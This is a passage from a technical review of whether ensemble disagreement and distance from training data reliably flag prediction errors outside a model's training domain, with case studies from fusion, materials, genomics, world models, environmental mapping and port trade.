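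Uncertainty estimates came closer to keeping up with errors in a nuclear fusion study. In *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction*, Kumar, Clauser and colleagues (2026) trained a five-member ensemble to predict how fast a plasma starts to drift vertically in a fusion reactor. They measured its errors against a slower physics solver. The 95% intervals covered 94.1% of cases from an existing machine, Alcator C-Mod, and 92.3% of simulated cases from a newer design, SPARC. For the most extreme SPARC plasmas, coverage was 88.7%. If errors are normally distributed, the ratio of error to uncertainty was about a fifth higher for these extreme cases than for C-Mod. This gap is much smaller than in most of the hard-shift tests, but the test was also milder because the model had trained on other simulated SPARC plasmas.

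Kumar and colleagues then trained the ensemble on C-Mod alone and applied it to SPARC plasmas with broadly similar parameters. Its average error on those plasmas was 2.3 times that of an ensemble trained on both machines, and its uncertainty was 3.2 times as large, so here uncertainty rose more than error. For 67% of the plasmas, uncertainty exceeded the limit for flagging, which was twice the average validation uncertainty.

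Whether the rule would have held for the other 33% depends on how the errors were distributed. The average error over all the plasmas was 18.7 per second, compared with 5.4 on C-Mod for the ensemble trained on both machines. If 5.4 is also a fair benchmark for the C-Mod-only ensemble, the rule holds as long as the error on the flagged plasmas averaged at least 25 per second. That is plausible, because the jointly trained ensemble's error averaged 18.3 on the most uncertain quarter of its test cases and 3.1 on the least uncertain quarter.

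## Why can an ensemble agree and still be wrong?

On an unfamiliar fusion reactor, disagreement between ensemble members rose more than error did, but in the engineering benchmark it rose far less. Both can happen because disagreement measures only the part of the error that differs between members.

### What disagreement can reveal

Suppose an ensemble has *M* members that predict *f*₁ to *f*_M, with mean *f̄*, and the true value is *y*. Each member's error is the sum of its distance from the mean and the mean's distance from the truth:

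$$f_i - y = (f_i - \bar f) + (\bar f - y)$$

We can square both sides and average over the members. The cross term vanishes because distances from a mean add up to zero, which leaves

$$(\bar f - y)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i (f_i - y)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_i (f_i - \bar f)^2$$

The squared error of the ensemble mean equals the members' average squared error minus their spread. Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby applied this identity to ensembles of neural networks in 1994, and it is now named after them.

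The squared error of the ensemble mean equals the members' average squared error minus their disagreement, measured as their variance around that mean. The ensemble's squared error can't be negative, so the members' average squared error is at least as large as their disagreement. If the members disagree widely, their average error must be high, but the ensemble mean may still be right because errors on opposite sides of the truth can cancel. If they agree closely, both their average error and the ensemble's error can be low or high.

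| Predictions | True value | Members' average squared error | Spread | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9, 10.0, 10.1 | 10 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0 |
| 9.9, 10.0, 10.1 | 15 | 25.007 | 0.007 | 25 |
| 5, 10, 15 | 10 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 0 |
| 5, 10, 15 | 15 | 41.7 | 16.7 | 25 |

In the second row, three predictions are within 0.2 of each other but about 5 from the truth. Nothing in the predictions distinguishes that row from the first.

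Adding members doesn't solve the problem. We can think of each member as a random draw from all the models that one training procedure could produce. At a given input, suppose those models' predictions have mean μ and variance *v*. The expected squared error of the ensemble mean is then

$$(\mu - y)^2 + \frac{v}{M}$$

The disagreement among an ensemble's members estimates *v*, the variance of their predictions. With 100 members, only *v*/100 enters the expected squared error of their average prediction. The rest of that error is (μ − *y*)², which the members share, where μ is a member's expected prediction and *y* is the true value. Adding members makes the estimate of *v* more precise but provides no information about the shared error.

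Disagreement can still predict error if the shared error tends to be large where *v* is large. This is often true because both are usually small where training data are plentiful. The rule is then stable only if a given level of disagreement comes with no more shared error in the new domain than in the old one.

### Where disagreement works

An early use of the rule was in molecular simulation. *Committee neural network potentials control generalization errors and enable active learning* describes a committee of eight neural networks that predict the energy of a group of water molecules and the force on each atom, in place of slow quantum-mechanical calculations. The paper's version of the rule is that if disagreement during a new simulation stays within the range seen for the training conditions, the committee should be accurate enough there too. The simulation can also limit disagreement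 by adding an energy penalty when it passes a threshold, which pushes the atoms back towards arrangements on which the networks agree.

Disagreement also guided the choice of training data. Starting from 20 random structures of liquid water, the procedure repeatedly added the ten structures on which the networks disagreed most. As the training set grew to about 100 structures, disagreement fell, and the error in the forces fell from about 60 to 42 millielectronvolts per ångström. When a committee trained only on liquid water then simulated a water surface, its networks disagreed most on the atoms at the surface, a region absent from the training data.

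The decomposition gives a rough estimate of how much error the eight networks shared. The average error was 48 for individual networks and 42 for the committee, so their disagreement must have been about √(48² − 42²), or 23. Even in familiar liquid water, disagreement was only about half the committee's actual error. This doesn't affect the rule as long as the ratio is the same in the new domain.

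Other comparisons have also favoured ensembles. Scalia, Grambow and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Scalable Uncertainty Estimation Methods for DNN-Based Molecular Property Prediction*, found that ensembles consistently beat dropout on a standard set of small molecules, though they described out-of-domain uncertainty as a remaining challenge. The strongest recent evidence comes from Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz (2026), in *A latent-space extrapolation grade built into graph atomic cluster expansion foundation potentials*. They trained three networks on the same 30,000 structures from a large materials database. The networks' disagreement had a rank correlation with force error of 0.72 on other structures from that database and 0.85 on a different database. The single-network measures they tried, which take less compute, reached at most 0.51 and 0.65 respectively.

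These correlations show that disagreement ranked the errors well. The rule also needs disagreement to have the same scale in both databases, which the correlations do not show. Disagreement also does not always rank errors well on familiar data. Mehdi, Cho and Isayev (2026, *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials*) tested a four-model ensemble on 3.76 million held-out molecules and found a rank correlation of only 0.23 between disagreement and energy error.

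### Carbon under compression and stretching

Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, followed disagreement step by step as models moved away from their training data. Their 4,788 configurations of carbon atoms cover diamond, graphite, and graphene in one and two layers. Most come from simulations of crystals vibrating with heat. Using 90% of the data for training, they built four ensembles of 100 models each:

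- Bootstrap: each network trains on a different random resample of the data.
- Random initialization: each network trains on the same data but starts from different weights.
- Snapshot: the members are copies of one network, saved at regular intervals late in its training.
- Dropout: the members are versions of one network, each with a different random tenth of its nodes switched off.

On the remaining 10% of the data, the four ensembles had similar errors. Disagreement among the bootstrap networks ranked those errors best but was often smaller than the errors themselves, especially for forces. Kurniawan and colleagues think this is because many configurations are snapshots of the same simulation. Resampling near-copies hardly changes the training set, so the networks would differ little.

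They then tested two properties outside the training data. One was the energy of a perfect crystal as they compressed or stretched it, usually by up to 10%. The other was the crystal's phonon frequencies, the rates at which its atoms vibrate together.

For graphene and graphite near their natural size, the correct energies lay within one standard deviation of the ensemble mean. Under greater strain, disagreement among the ensemble's members rose at first, but more slowly than the error. It then levelled off or fell while the error kept growing. All four ensembles behaved this way, although for graphene and graphite this appeared only when Kurniawan and colleagues extended the strain range to 20%.

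The results for diamond were worse. Most of the correct energies lay more than one standard deviation from the ensemble mean, whereas about a third would if the errors followed a calibrated normal distribution. The ensembles predicted that diamond's energy levels off as the crystal stretches, but it rises. Predicted phonon frequencies were also reasonable for graphene and graphite, but the errors for diamond were so large that even wide uncertainty bands did not cover them.

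Kurniawan and colleagues trained a more modern model, SchNet, on the same data. SchNet is a graph neural network that learns its own description of each atom's surroundings. The ensemble's disagreement was again too small outside the training data, and in some cases it levelled off.

The result is false reassurance only if disagreement on the strained crystals stays below the user's limit or falls back below it. Kurniawan and colleagues set no limit, so their curves don't show how often that would happen. The curves do show that disagreement can be the same for a mildly strained crystal with a small error and a severely compressed one with a large error.

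### Explanations for the carbon result

Extrapolation explains the ensemble's errors but not the agreement among its members. Kurniawan and colleagues compared atomic surroundings and found that strongly compressed graphene and graphite lay outside the training data, while strained diamond barely overlapped with it. The dataset had 843 diamond configurations, but its only deliberately strained crystals were single layers of graphene. Large errors are unsurprising here, but one would also expect the members to disagree.

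Perhaps the ensemble members were too similar. Raising the share of switched-off nodes above 10% increased disagreement for stretched diamond, but under compression neither the disagreement nor the error changed much. At 80%, the network could no longer learn the shape of the energy curve and predicted almost the same energy everywhere.

Kurniawan and colleagues also suspected the hyperbolic tangent, the function that each node applies to its input, because its output stays between −1 and 1. Far from the training data, most nodes might reach these limits, and further compression would then barely change any member's prediction. In graphene compressed to a lattice spacing of 2.0 ångströms, the last layer's outputs were indeed at the limits and disagreement was low. At 2.3 ångströms, the outputs were more varied and disagreement was higher. But the outputs were also at the limits near the natural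 spacing, where the model was interpolating, so this saturation is not specific to extrapolation. SchNet normally uses a function with no upper limit, which also counts against saturation as the whole explanation, and the cause remains unknown.

### Errors built into every member

Ensemble members trained on the same data lack the same cases, and members with the same design tend to fill those gaps in the same way, so they can agree on a wrong answer. *Do Perturbation Predictors Learn Gene Interactions?* (Gao, 2026) traces much of the shared error to a specific component. Ensembles of reward models, which score a language model's answers, run the same risk.

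Gao studied models that predict how activating two genes together changes the activity of about 5,000 genes in a cell. The training data included each gene activated on its own but not the pair. The simplest prediction is the sum of the two single-gene effects, and the difference between a model's prediction and that sum is its estimate of how the genes interact. Gao calls the average size of this difference *additive disagreement*.

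Gao compared both kinds of disagreement with the error on 75 test predictions from GEARS, a neural network that passes information between related genes. The rank correlation with error was 0.348 for the variance among three independently trained copies and 0.982 for additive disagreement. Much of GEARS's error came from its map of which genes tend to be active together, and removing the map cut the average error from 0.0336 to 0.0228. All three copies contained the same map, so retraining from a new random start could not expose its effect.

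The correlation of 0.982 between GEARS's additive disagreement and its error is unsurprising, because the simple sum was much more accurate than GEARS. GEARS had the larger error on all 75 predictions, with an average of 0.0336 against 0.0142 for the sum. When a reference is much more accurate than a model, the model's distance from the reference nearly equals its error. The size of GEARS's predictions, which requires no reference, had a correlation of 0.978 with its error. For ridge regression, the most accurate model in the test, the correlation between additive disagreement and error was only 0.528.

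Additive disagreement was a more reliable guide to error than prediction size on a second dataset, where its correlation with error was at least 0.767 for every model. But its usefulness depends on which errors matter to the user. When Gao counted only the 20 genes whose activity changed most, the ROC-AUC of additive disagreement for detecting failed predictions fell from 0.990 to 0.619.

GEARS was not worth using even when additive disagreement was low. After Gao discarded the half of its predictions with the highest disagreement, the rest still had an average error of 0.0207, higher than the simple sum's average error over all the pairs.

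### Agreement about unfamiliar actions

A world model predicts how an environment will respond to actions, so that a robot or game-playing program can plan ahead. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) tested five world models on a simulated running cheetah. The five started training from different random weights but shared one fixed image encoder.

The ensemble's disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.678 with the error in the predicted future when the actions came from a policy trained for the task, but 0.027 (95% interval −0.03 to 0.08) when the actions were random. The correlation weakened as either the starting situations or the actions became less familiar.

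The networks' predicted futures also varied less than the real ones and lay closer to the training data. If every member predicts something close to familiar situations, the members will agree even when the real cheetah does something new. Vakalis doesn't establish that this caused the failure. In two other families of world models, disagreement correlated with error at 0.776 and 0.417 across a mix of familiar and unfamiliar conditions, so the failure isn't universal.

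### Combinations missing from the data

Sometimes the missing information would mislead any model. Suppose a material contains elements A and B in proportions *x*_A and *x*_B, and the training data include many materials with A and many with B, but none with both. The product *x*_A*x*_B is then zero at every training point. If a function *g* fits the data, so does

$$g(x) + \lambda\, x_A x_B$$

for any value of λ. In a material that is half A and half B, changing λ from 0 to 8 changes the prediction by 2. No amount of further data on materials with only one of the elements can determine which value is right.

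Sevi and Laulainen (2026) use this example in *Stable but Hidden* to prove that an ensemble's disagreement can be zero even when the functions compatible with the data differ by an arbitrarily large amount. The disagreement is zero whenever every member extends the data to the missing combinations in the same way. The argument resembles the impossibility proof with two opposite labellings, but chemists often encounter this kind of gap in the data.

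They also checked whether disagreement reveals such gaps in practice. They used four sets of catalysts, each made from six elements, which gives 60 pairs in total. For each pair, they withheld every catalyst that contained both elements and measured how badly three types of model predicted the withheld catalysts. They then compared these errors with the disagreement in an ensemble of seven models.

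| Analysis | Result |
|---|---|
| All 60 pairs together | Correlation 0.63 |
| Allowing for pairs that share an element | Correlation 0.62 (90% interval 0.37 to 0.79) |
| Different models for disagreement and difficulty | Correlation 0.043 (90% interval −0.42 to 0.49) |
| Different models, fitted on three sets and tested on the fourth | R² of −0.53 |

The first correlation between disagreement and difficulty looks strong, and it remains after the correction for shared elements. But three of the seven ensemble members were the same types of model that Sevi and Laulainen had used to measure difficulty. This matters because, by the Krogh–Vedelsby decomposition, the members' average error includes their spread, so one member's extreme prediction raises both disagreement and measured difficulty. When Sevi and Laulainen used separate models to measure disagreement and difficulty, the correlation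 almost disappeared.

Disagreement may still be useful. The last interval is wide enough to include a moderate correlation, and both groups of models still contained a Gaussian process. Some overlap is also legitimate, because a user of the rule wants to predict the error of their own ensemble. Yet even with the overlap, disagreement predicted error poorly on a new set of catalysts (R² = 0.11).

The three types of model ranked the pairs by difficulty almost identically, with an agreement score of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. This suggests that the difficulty came mostly from the missing data rather than from any one type of model.

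Missing combinations don't always reduce accuracy much. In a second test, on a large materials database, Sevi and Laulainen removed the joint data for 30 pairs of elements. The models then ranked the affected materials less accurately for 90% of the pairs, but the median fall in rank correlation was only 0.023.

### Proposed remedies and their evidence

Making the members more varied helps only if the variation involves the source of the error. The carbon ensembles still missed large errors even though their members differed in data, starting weights and active nodes. The catalyst ensemble combined Gaussian processes, decision trees, a neural network and a polynomial model, but it was still not a reliable guide.

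Sevi and Laulainen illustrate the right kind of variation with an artificial ensemble of three members: *g*, *g* + Λ*x*_A*x*_B and *g* − Λ*x*_A*x*_B, where Λ is the largest interaction the user considers possible. Its disagreement grows in proportion to Λ, as it should, whereas the disagreement of ordinary ensembles stays the same. But the user has to know which interaction is missing and how large it could be.

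Another idea is to combine disagreement with distance from the training data. Vakalis found that a fixed combination slightly improved the ranking of errors in the family of world models used to design it. In the other two families it lowered the correlation, from 0.776 to 0.756 and from 0.417 to 0.388.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Misspecified Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials* (Perez, Subramanyam and colleagues, 2025) addresses misspecification, which means that no single choice of parameters can reproduce all the training data. If we fit a straight line to each of many resamples of a large dataset drawn from a gentle curve, the lines will almost coincide, but none will follow the curve. Similarly, training each ensemble member to minimize average error makes the members agree on the best compromise, but their agreement does not measure how poorly that compromise fits.

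Their method forces the ensemble members to differ. For each training value, it finds the parameters that reproduce that value exactly while fitting the rest as well as possible. In the example, this gives a fan of lines, one through each point. The method then draws 500 models at random from the smallest box in parameter space that contains all these solutions.

Perez and colleagues applied this method to tungsten. The range from the lowest to the highest of the 500 predictions did not contain the correct value for 2.1% of held-out energies and 3.3% of held-out forces. But it did contain the correct value for every property they tested that was not in the training data, including the energies of different crystal structures, defects and surfaces.

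The ranges were sometimes far wider than necessary. For surface energies, the ensemble's standard deviation was about four times the actual error. The training set also covered an unusually wide variety of atomic arrangements, so this was probably an easier test than the one on carbon. When Perez and colleagues applied the method to a large pretrained model, only 1% of energies fell outside the range, but the test data came from the same database as the training half.

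The method can't reveal a missing combination. If a model already fits every training value exactly, forcing it through each value in turn doesn't change the model, so the ensemble has no spread.

Mehdi and colleagues instead train a separate classifier, PROBE, to predict which energies are unreliable. It takes the original network's internal representation of a molecule as input and estimates whether the energy error exceeds 1.64 kilocalories per mole. On the 3.76 million held-out molecules, PROBE was right 71.6% of the time, compared with 57.6% for ensemble disagreement and 60% for calling every prediction reliable.

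That comparison is somewhat unfair to the ensemble. Mehdi and colleagues labelled as unreliable the half of the molecules with the highest disagreement, and random labels in the same proportion would have been right 50% of the time. Disagreement was therefore somewhat informative, but less so than PROBE's output. The predictions that PROBE classified as reliable had an average error of 1.19 kilocalories per mole, compared with 4.21 for the rest.

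However, an error predictor is also a model fitted to labelled cases, so it may fail on unfamiliar ones for the same reasons as the model whose errors it predicts. Lysogorskiy and colleagues note that users must separately assess its reliability outside its training data. Users can do this with an extrapolation split that withholds the same groups from both models.

The most direct remedy for a known gap in the data is to measure some of the missing cases. Sevi and Laulainen took 20 random measurements for each pair of elements, about 3% of the catalysts they had withheld. They could then partly predict which pairs would be hardest in a set of catalysts they had not used for fitting (rank correlations up to 0.54), but they still could not reliably predict the size of the errors.

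## Is distance from the training data a safer guide than predicted uncertainty?

Ensemble members can make the same wrong prediction because they fill a gap in the training data in the same way. Distance from the training data does not depend on their predictions, so it can reveal the gap even when they agree. Environmental mapping researchers have used this idea to build the most explicit version of the rule.

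### The area of applicability

An environmental map usually starts from field samples at a limited number of sites. A model learns to predict, say, the number of plant species from climate and satellite data. Because those data exist for every location, the model can fill in the whole map, including regions nobody has sampled. Meyer and Pebesma (2021), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, define the map's area of applicability as the part where the model could learn the relevant relationships from its training data and where, on average, its cross-validation error applies. This is similar to the rule based on predicted uncertainty, but it uses distance instead, and the expected error is comparable to the test error rather than at or below it.

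The calculation has six steps:

1. Scale each input by subtracting its training mean and dividing by its training standard deviation σ.
2. Multiply each scaled input by its importance *w* in the model. For a random forest, this is the rise in squared error when one shuffles that input's values.
3. Measure the distance from the new point to the nearest training point.
4. Divide by *d̄*, the average distance between all pairs of training points. The result is the dissimilarity index:

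$$\mathrm{DI}(x) = \frac{1}{\bar d}\,\min_i \sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2\left(\frac{x_j - x_{ij}}{\sigma_j}\right)^2}$$

5. Calculate the index for every training point too, but measure to the nearest training point in a different cross-validation fold (one of the parts that cross-validation holds out in turn).
6. Discard outliers among these training values, meaning any that lie more than 1.5 interquartile ranges above the third quartile. The largest remaining value is the limit.

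An index of 0 means that the new point has the same inputs as some training point. An index above 1 means that the distance from the new point to its nearest training point is greater than the average distance between training points.

In an invented example, the inputs are temperature and yearly rainfall. Temperature has a standard deviation of 4 °C and an importance of 3, and rainfall has a standard deviation of 200 mm and an importance of 2. A new site is 2 °C warmer and 200 mm wetter than the nearest training site. These differences are 0.5 and 1 standard deviations, or 1.5 and 2 after multiplying by importance, so the distance is √(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5. If training sites are 4.5 apart on average, the index is 2.5/4.5 = 0.56.

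Suppose the quartiles of the training values are 0.10 and 0.26. Values above 0.26 + 1.5 × 0.16 = 0.50 are outliers. If the largest remaining value is 0.48, that is the limit, and the new site lies outside the area. A site 2 °C warmer but equally wet would have an index of 0.33 and lie inside.

A limit this close to the maximum is one of the looser readings of "near", so the user still needs to check dominance.

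### Tests on simulated maps

Meyer and Pebesma tested the method on 972 artificial mapping tasks. In each, they calculated a quantity across Europe from six climate variables, so they knew its true value everywhere. They sampled 25 to 100 random sites, trained a random forest on 19 climate variables, and compared its predictions with the true values in about 82,000 map cells. On average, the error inside the area of applicability matched the cross-validation error, and the error outside was much larger. In the one task they describe in detail, where the quantity ranged from 0 to 1, the root-mean-square error was 0.08 in cross-validation, 0.07 inside the area and 0.44 outside it.

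The match is less conclusive than it looks. If the two errors agree only on average, the error inside the area must have been higher than the cross-validation error in some tasks, which counts as false reassurance under the rule. The simulations are also not a fully independent test of the limit. In the preprint of the same paper, Meyer and Pebesma (2020) set the limit at the 95th percentile of the training values, which they chose from six candidates because it made the two errors match on simulations of this design. The published limit uses a different formula but gives a similar value in the detailed example, 0.64 instead of 0.59.

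The simulations were also an easy test for the index. The simulated quantity was an exact function of the climate variables, without noise, so most of the error came from gaps in the training data, which the index measures. Meyer and Pebesma expect a weaker relation between index and error where the inputs explain the outcome poorly. Even in the simulations, the index was better at marking the edge of the area than at estimating the size of errors within it. Meyer and Pebesma fitted a curve that converts the index into an expected error, and inside the area its estimates had an average R² of only 0.21 against the true errors.

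### The test error and the area belong together

The way a user divides the data for cross-validation affects both the test error and the limit. Meyer and Pebesma showed this with 500 training points in 50 tight clusters:

| Cross-validation | Its error | Area of applicability | True error inside the area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random folds | 0.019 | Small, close to the clusters | 0.022 |
| Whole clusters held out | 0.036 | Much larger | 0.046 |

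With random folds, nearly every held-out point has a close neighbour in the training data, so the error and the distance limit are both low. The low limit confines the area to places near the clusters. Holding out whole clusters raises both the error and the limit, which enlarges the area. The true error was higher than the cross-validation error by 16% with random folds and by 28% with whole clusters held out. A user who combined the low error from random folds with the larger area from held-out clusters would underestimate the error far more, expecting 0.019 where the true error was 0.046.

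Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, compared kinds of cross-validation on simulated maps of forest biomass in the Amazon basin. They varied the training sites from an even spread across the map to a separate region outside it, and repeated each design 100 times. When the sites were clustered, random cross-validation underestimated the error for the whole map. It also gave a much smaller area of applicability, the part of the map where the error estimate is expected to hold, than other kinds of cross-validation did. Estimated and true errors were closer when compared only within that area.

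The choice of held-out sites can greatly change the estimated accuracy on real data. In earlier work cited by Linnenbrink and colleagues, R² for a global map of soil nematodes was 0.46 under random cross-validation and 0.19 when the held-out sites were far from the training sites. But holding out distant sites can overstate the error if the map never requires such distant predictions. Linnenbrink and colleagues recommend choosing folds so that distances from held-out points to the remaining training points resemble those from map locations to the training points. In their simulations, this gave reliable estimates for every design except the one with training sites in a separate region. In that design, no division of the data could reproduce conditions in the mapped region, and every form of cross-validation they tried underestimated the error across the whole map.

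### Counting neighbours

The dissimilarity index depends on only the nearest training point. A new site with one similar training site can have the same index as a site with fifty, even though that one site may be a mistake or an exception. Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation of local training data point densities*, address this by counting the training points whose distance from the new point is within the limit. A count of zero means the new point is outside the area of applicability.

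They tested the count on one of the artificial European maps, with 100 training sites either spread at random or grouped in ten clusters:

| Training sites | Cross-validation error | Error on whole map | Error inside the area | Share of map inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.044 | 90% |
| Clustered | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.078 | 96% |

The rule held inside the area in both cases. With random sites, the whole-map error was twice the cross-validation error, so the excluded tenth of the map must have had an error of about 0.3.

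Errors inside the area varied widely around the average. They were above the cross-validation error in places with few similar training points and well below it in places with many. The area therefore passes the test only if enough of the new points lie where training data are dense. A user interested only in sparsely covered habitats could trust the same map too much.

The count also predicted the size of the error better than the distance index did. Schumacher and colleagues used only cross-validation results to fit one curve that predicted error from the index and another that predicted it from the count. They then compared these predictions with the true errors inside the area. With random sites, R² was 0.57 for the index and 0.74 for the count. With clustered sites, it was 0.40 for the index and 0.71 for the count. On a real map of plant species in South America, much of the western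 Amazon had a low index but also a low count, so predictions there relied on only a few similar sites.

The count alone does not determine the error, because one training point may be enough where the outcome hardly varies with the inputs, while many may not be enough where it varies sharply or the data are noisy. The count also does not yet change the boundary of the area, which still depends on the nearest neighbour.

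### Learning the cutoff from held-out clusters

Schultz and colleagues, whose work on materials came up earlier for its four definitions of a domain, also use density but learn the cutoff from prediction errors. Their method, kernel density estimation, places a small hump over each training point and adds the humps together. The dissimilarity of a new point *x* is

$$d(x) = 1 - \frac{\text{density at } x}{\text{highest density at any training point}}$$

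It is 0 where training data are densest and 1 where no hump reaches.

Schultz and colleagues find the cutoff by repeatedly holding out part of the data, sometimes a random fifth and sometimes a whole cluster of similar materials, so that the held-out points vary in how much they resemble the training data. They sort these points by dissimilarity into about ten bins and call a bin good if the model's error there is lower than the error from always predicting the training average. They then choose the cutoff that best separates good bins from bad, as measured by a combination of precision (the share of bins below the cutoff that are good) and recall (the share of good bins that fall below the cutoff).

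Schultz and colleagues tried this on five datasets with four types of model each. The separation was perfect in 16 of the 20 combinations and fairly good in the other four, where the combined scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 out of 1. They caution that the perfect scores are partly due to the binning, and that choosing the cutoff with the highest score can overfit. With so few bins, any steady rise in error with dissimilarity is enough for a perfect score.

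The results for individual predictions are less encouraging. A prediction counts as good here if its error is below the average deviation of the outcomes from their mean. In 7 of the 20 combinations, the best cutoff accepted essentially every point. For the random forest on superconductors, the best cutoff scored 0.77 without filtering out anything, even though 38% of the predictions were bad, so a user who looked only at the score would wrongly think the cutoff was working.

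Beating the training average is also a much lower standard than matching the in-domain test error. If a model's in-domain error is 0.3 standard deviations of the outcome, a bin with three times that error, 0.9, still counts as good. To test the rule with this method, a user could call a bin good only if its error is at most the in-domain test error. Schultz and colleagues tried stricter standards for individual predictions on artificial data. When they cut the tolerated error to a quarter, 97% of accepted predictions still met the standard, but the share of good predictions accepted fell from 86% to 73%. When they cut it to a hundredth, only 19% of accepted predictions met the standard.

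The method needs distinct clusters to hold out. On artificial data without clusters, every held-out point was too similar to the training data to show where the model would fail, and the resulting cutoff was useless.

### A test on Russian ports

*Watching Trade from Space* (Jung, 2025) shows how the dissimilarity index performs when nobody can measure the error. It estimates the trade passing through each port from satellite radar images, night-time lights and 90 recorded characteristics such as channel depth. Jung trained the model on 68 ports in the United States, then applied it to 35 ports in Russia, which publishes no trade statistics for individual ports.

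None of the 35 Russian ports had an index above the US maximum, so a limit set at that maximum would accept them all. But 33 of them lay in the top quarter of the US range, so a limit at the US average would almost certainly have rejected most of them. Dominance also very probably fails. If error rises with the index, we should expect a larger average error in Russia than in the US tests, where the median port's error was already a factor of 2.9.

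Error seems to rise with the index, though this is uncertain and the relation is weak. Jung checked by repeatedly training on a random half of the US ports and testing on the other half. Across 60 splits, the rank correlation between index and error averaged 0.25 and was positive in 56. A correlation of 0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the error ranks, so the index can identify a group of ports with somewhat larger errors but is little help in judging the error for any one port. Jung therefore uses the Russian predictions to compare ports and periods, not to state how much trade each port handled.

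### What distance cannot detect

The index measures only how unusual the inputs are, so it cannot detect conditional shift, a change in how the outcome depends on them. In Jung's study, the US figures cover cargo that clears customs, while the European ones cover all tonnage that crosses the quay, including domestic freight. When Jung trained the model on one continent and tested it on the other, it ranked ports fairly well, with correlations of 0.58 and 0.62. But R² was −80 in one direction and −32 in the other, so the squared errors were many times those of always predicting the average. Adding a constant to all the predictions raised R² to about 0.3. Measuring the distance between ports could not have revealed this difference, because a European port with the same inputs as an American one would still have a different recorded tonnage. Jung knew of it from the definitions of the two statistics.

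A missing input causes a similar failure, as when a soil model that doesn't include temperature is applied to colder soil. Linnenbrink and colleagues warn that when important inputs are missing, a region can differ fundamentally from the training data without looking unusual in the inputs the model has. For the same reason, Meyer and Pebesma call the area of applicability a precondition for reliable predictions that should "in no way be regarded as a guarantee".

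Weighting by importance can have the same effect even when the variable is among the inputs. Suppose a model of fish numbers is trained only on freshwater lakes, where salinity has a standard deviation of 0.1 grams per litre. A salt lake with 35 grams per litre is about 350 standard deviations away. But because salinity barely varies in the training data, the model learns almost nothing from it, and its importance may be only 0.001. Weighting then shrinks the difference to 0.35, and the salt lake may look like another freshwater lake. Checking each input's range would catch this, and is worth doing alongside the weighted index.

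Distances also become less informative as the number of inputs grows. With *p* independent inputs, each with a standard deviation of 1, the average squared distance between two random points is 2*p*. If a new point moves five standard deviations away from the mean in one input, its average squared distance to the training points rises to 2*p* + 25. This makes the typical distance 2.7 times as large with two inputs, but only 0.6% larger with 1,000, which is less than the ordinary variation between points. With that many inputs, the nearest training point is also almost as far away as an average one, so every new point gets a similar index.

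Real inputs are usually correlated, which makes the problem milder. When Schultz and colleagues increased the number of inputs from 25 to 1,000 on one dataset, the score for separating good predictions from bad was about 0.09 lower with the larger sets of inputs than with 25 or 50. They recommend selecting a modest number of relevant inputs. Weighting inputs by importance also helps because it shrinks the irrelevant dimensions, although Meyer and Pebesma acknowledge that the weighting has no formal statistical justification.

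Distance also depends on how the user expresses each input. Replacing rainfall with its logarithm leaves a random forest's predictions unchanged, because the trees use only the order of the values. But it changes the distances, which can move a site into or out of the area.

### Distance and predicted uncertainty compared

On Meyer and Pebesma's detailed simulated map, distance was clearly the better guide. The distance index had a correlation of 0.71 with the absolute error, or 0.62 without importance weights. The spread among the forest's 500 trees, a common uncertainty estimate for such maps, did not match the pattern of errors. Tree-based models had the same weakness in the engineering benchmark, whereas distance keeps growing beyond the training range.

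Khurshid, Loganathan and Duvinage (2024) reach the opposite conclusion in *Comparative Evaluation of Applicability Domain Definition Methods for Regression Models*. They conclude that measures based on the model's own confidence are more powerful than those based only on the inputs. They compared eight measures on seven regression models and five public datasets, including house prices and wine quality. The input-based measures included the distance to the five nearest training points, and the confidence-based ones included the spread of an ensemble's predictions. The best of the eight was their own proposal, a Bayesian neural network, which learns a range of plausible values for each weight and takes the spread of 1,000 predictions as the uncertainty.

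These findings are compatible because the two tests involve different sources of error. Khurshid and colleagues scored each measure on each dataset's own test set, where presumably few points lie far from the training data. Errors there come mostly from noise and from outcomes that are hard to predict, and distance contains no information about either. For example, two houses can be equally close to the training data even if prices are uniform on one street and vary widely on the other. An ensemble can reflect that difference. On a map that extends into unsampled regions, many of the largest errors come from the lack of data, which distance measures directly.

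Distance can also show where predicted uncertainty is reliable. Schultz and colleagues compared the uncertainties of their ensembles with the errors in each bin and found that the match generally worsened as dissimilarity grew. In 9 of the 20 combinations, a cutoff on dissimilarity perfectly separated the bins with acceptable uncertainties from the rest. It did so for the random forest on all five datasets, but rarely for the neural networks and never for the linear models. This is evidence for applying a distance limit first and then using predicted uncertainty to choose among the points that pass.

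*Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance* (Jacobs, Schultz and colleagues, 2024) presents 33 publicly available random forests that predict properties such as the strength of steel. Each model returns a calibrated error bar and a separate assessment of whether the material lies in the model's domain, based on the density of nearby training data. Jacobs and colleagues note that few published materials models come with reliable versions of either.

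Requiring a point to pass both the distance check and the uncertainty check lowers the risk of accepting an unreliable prediction that one check misses, but fewer points pass. Using both would have helped little with the winter air-quality readings, because neither check detects a change in the relation between inputs and outcome.

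## Does in-domain accuracy predict out-of-domain accuracy for classifiers and language models?

For classifiers, researchers have compared in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy across thousands of trained models. Their results bear on two claims that are easy to confuse:

- The ranking claim is that a model with better in-domain accuracy than another will also have better out-of-domain accuracy.
- The ceiling claim is that a model's out-of-domain error is no higher than its in-domain error.

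The rule is the ceiling claim, restricted to cleared points. Most published evidence supports the ranking claim, which can be true even when the ceiling claim is false.

### A rebuilt test set

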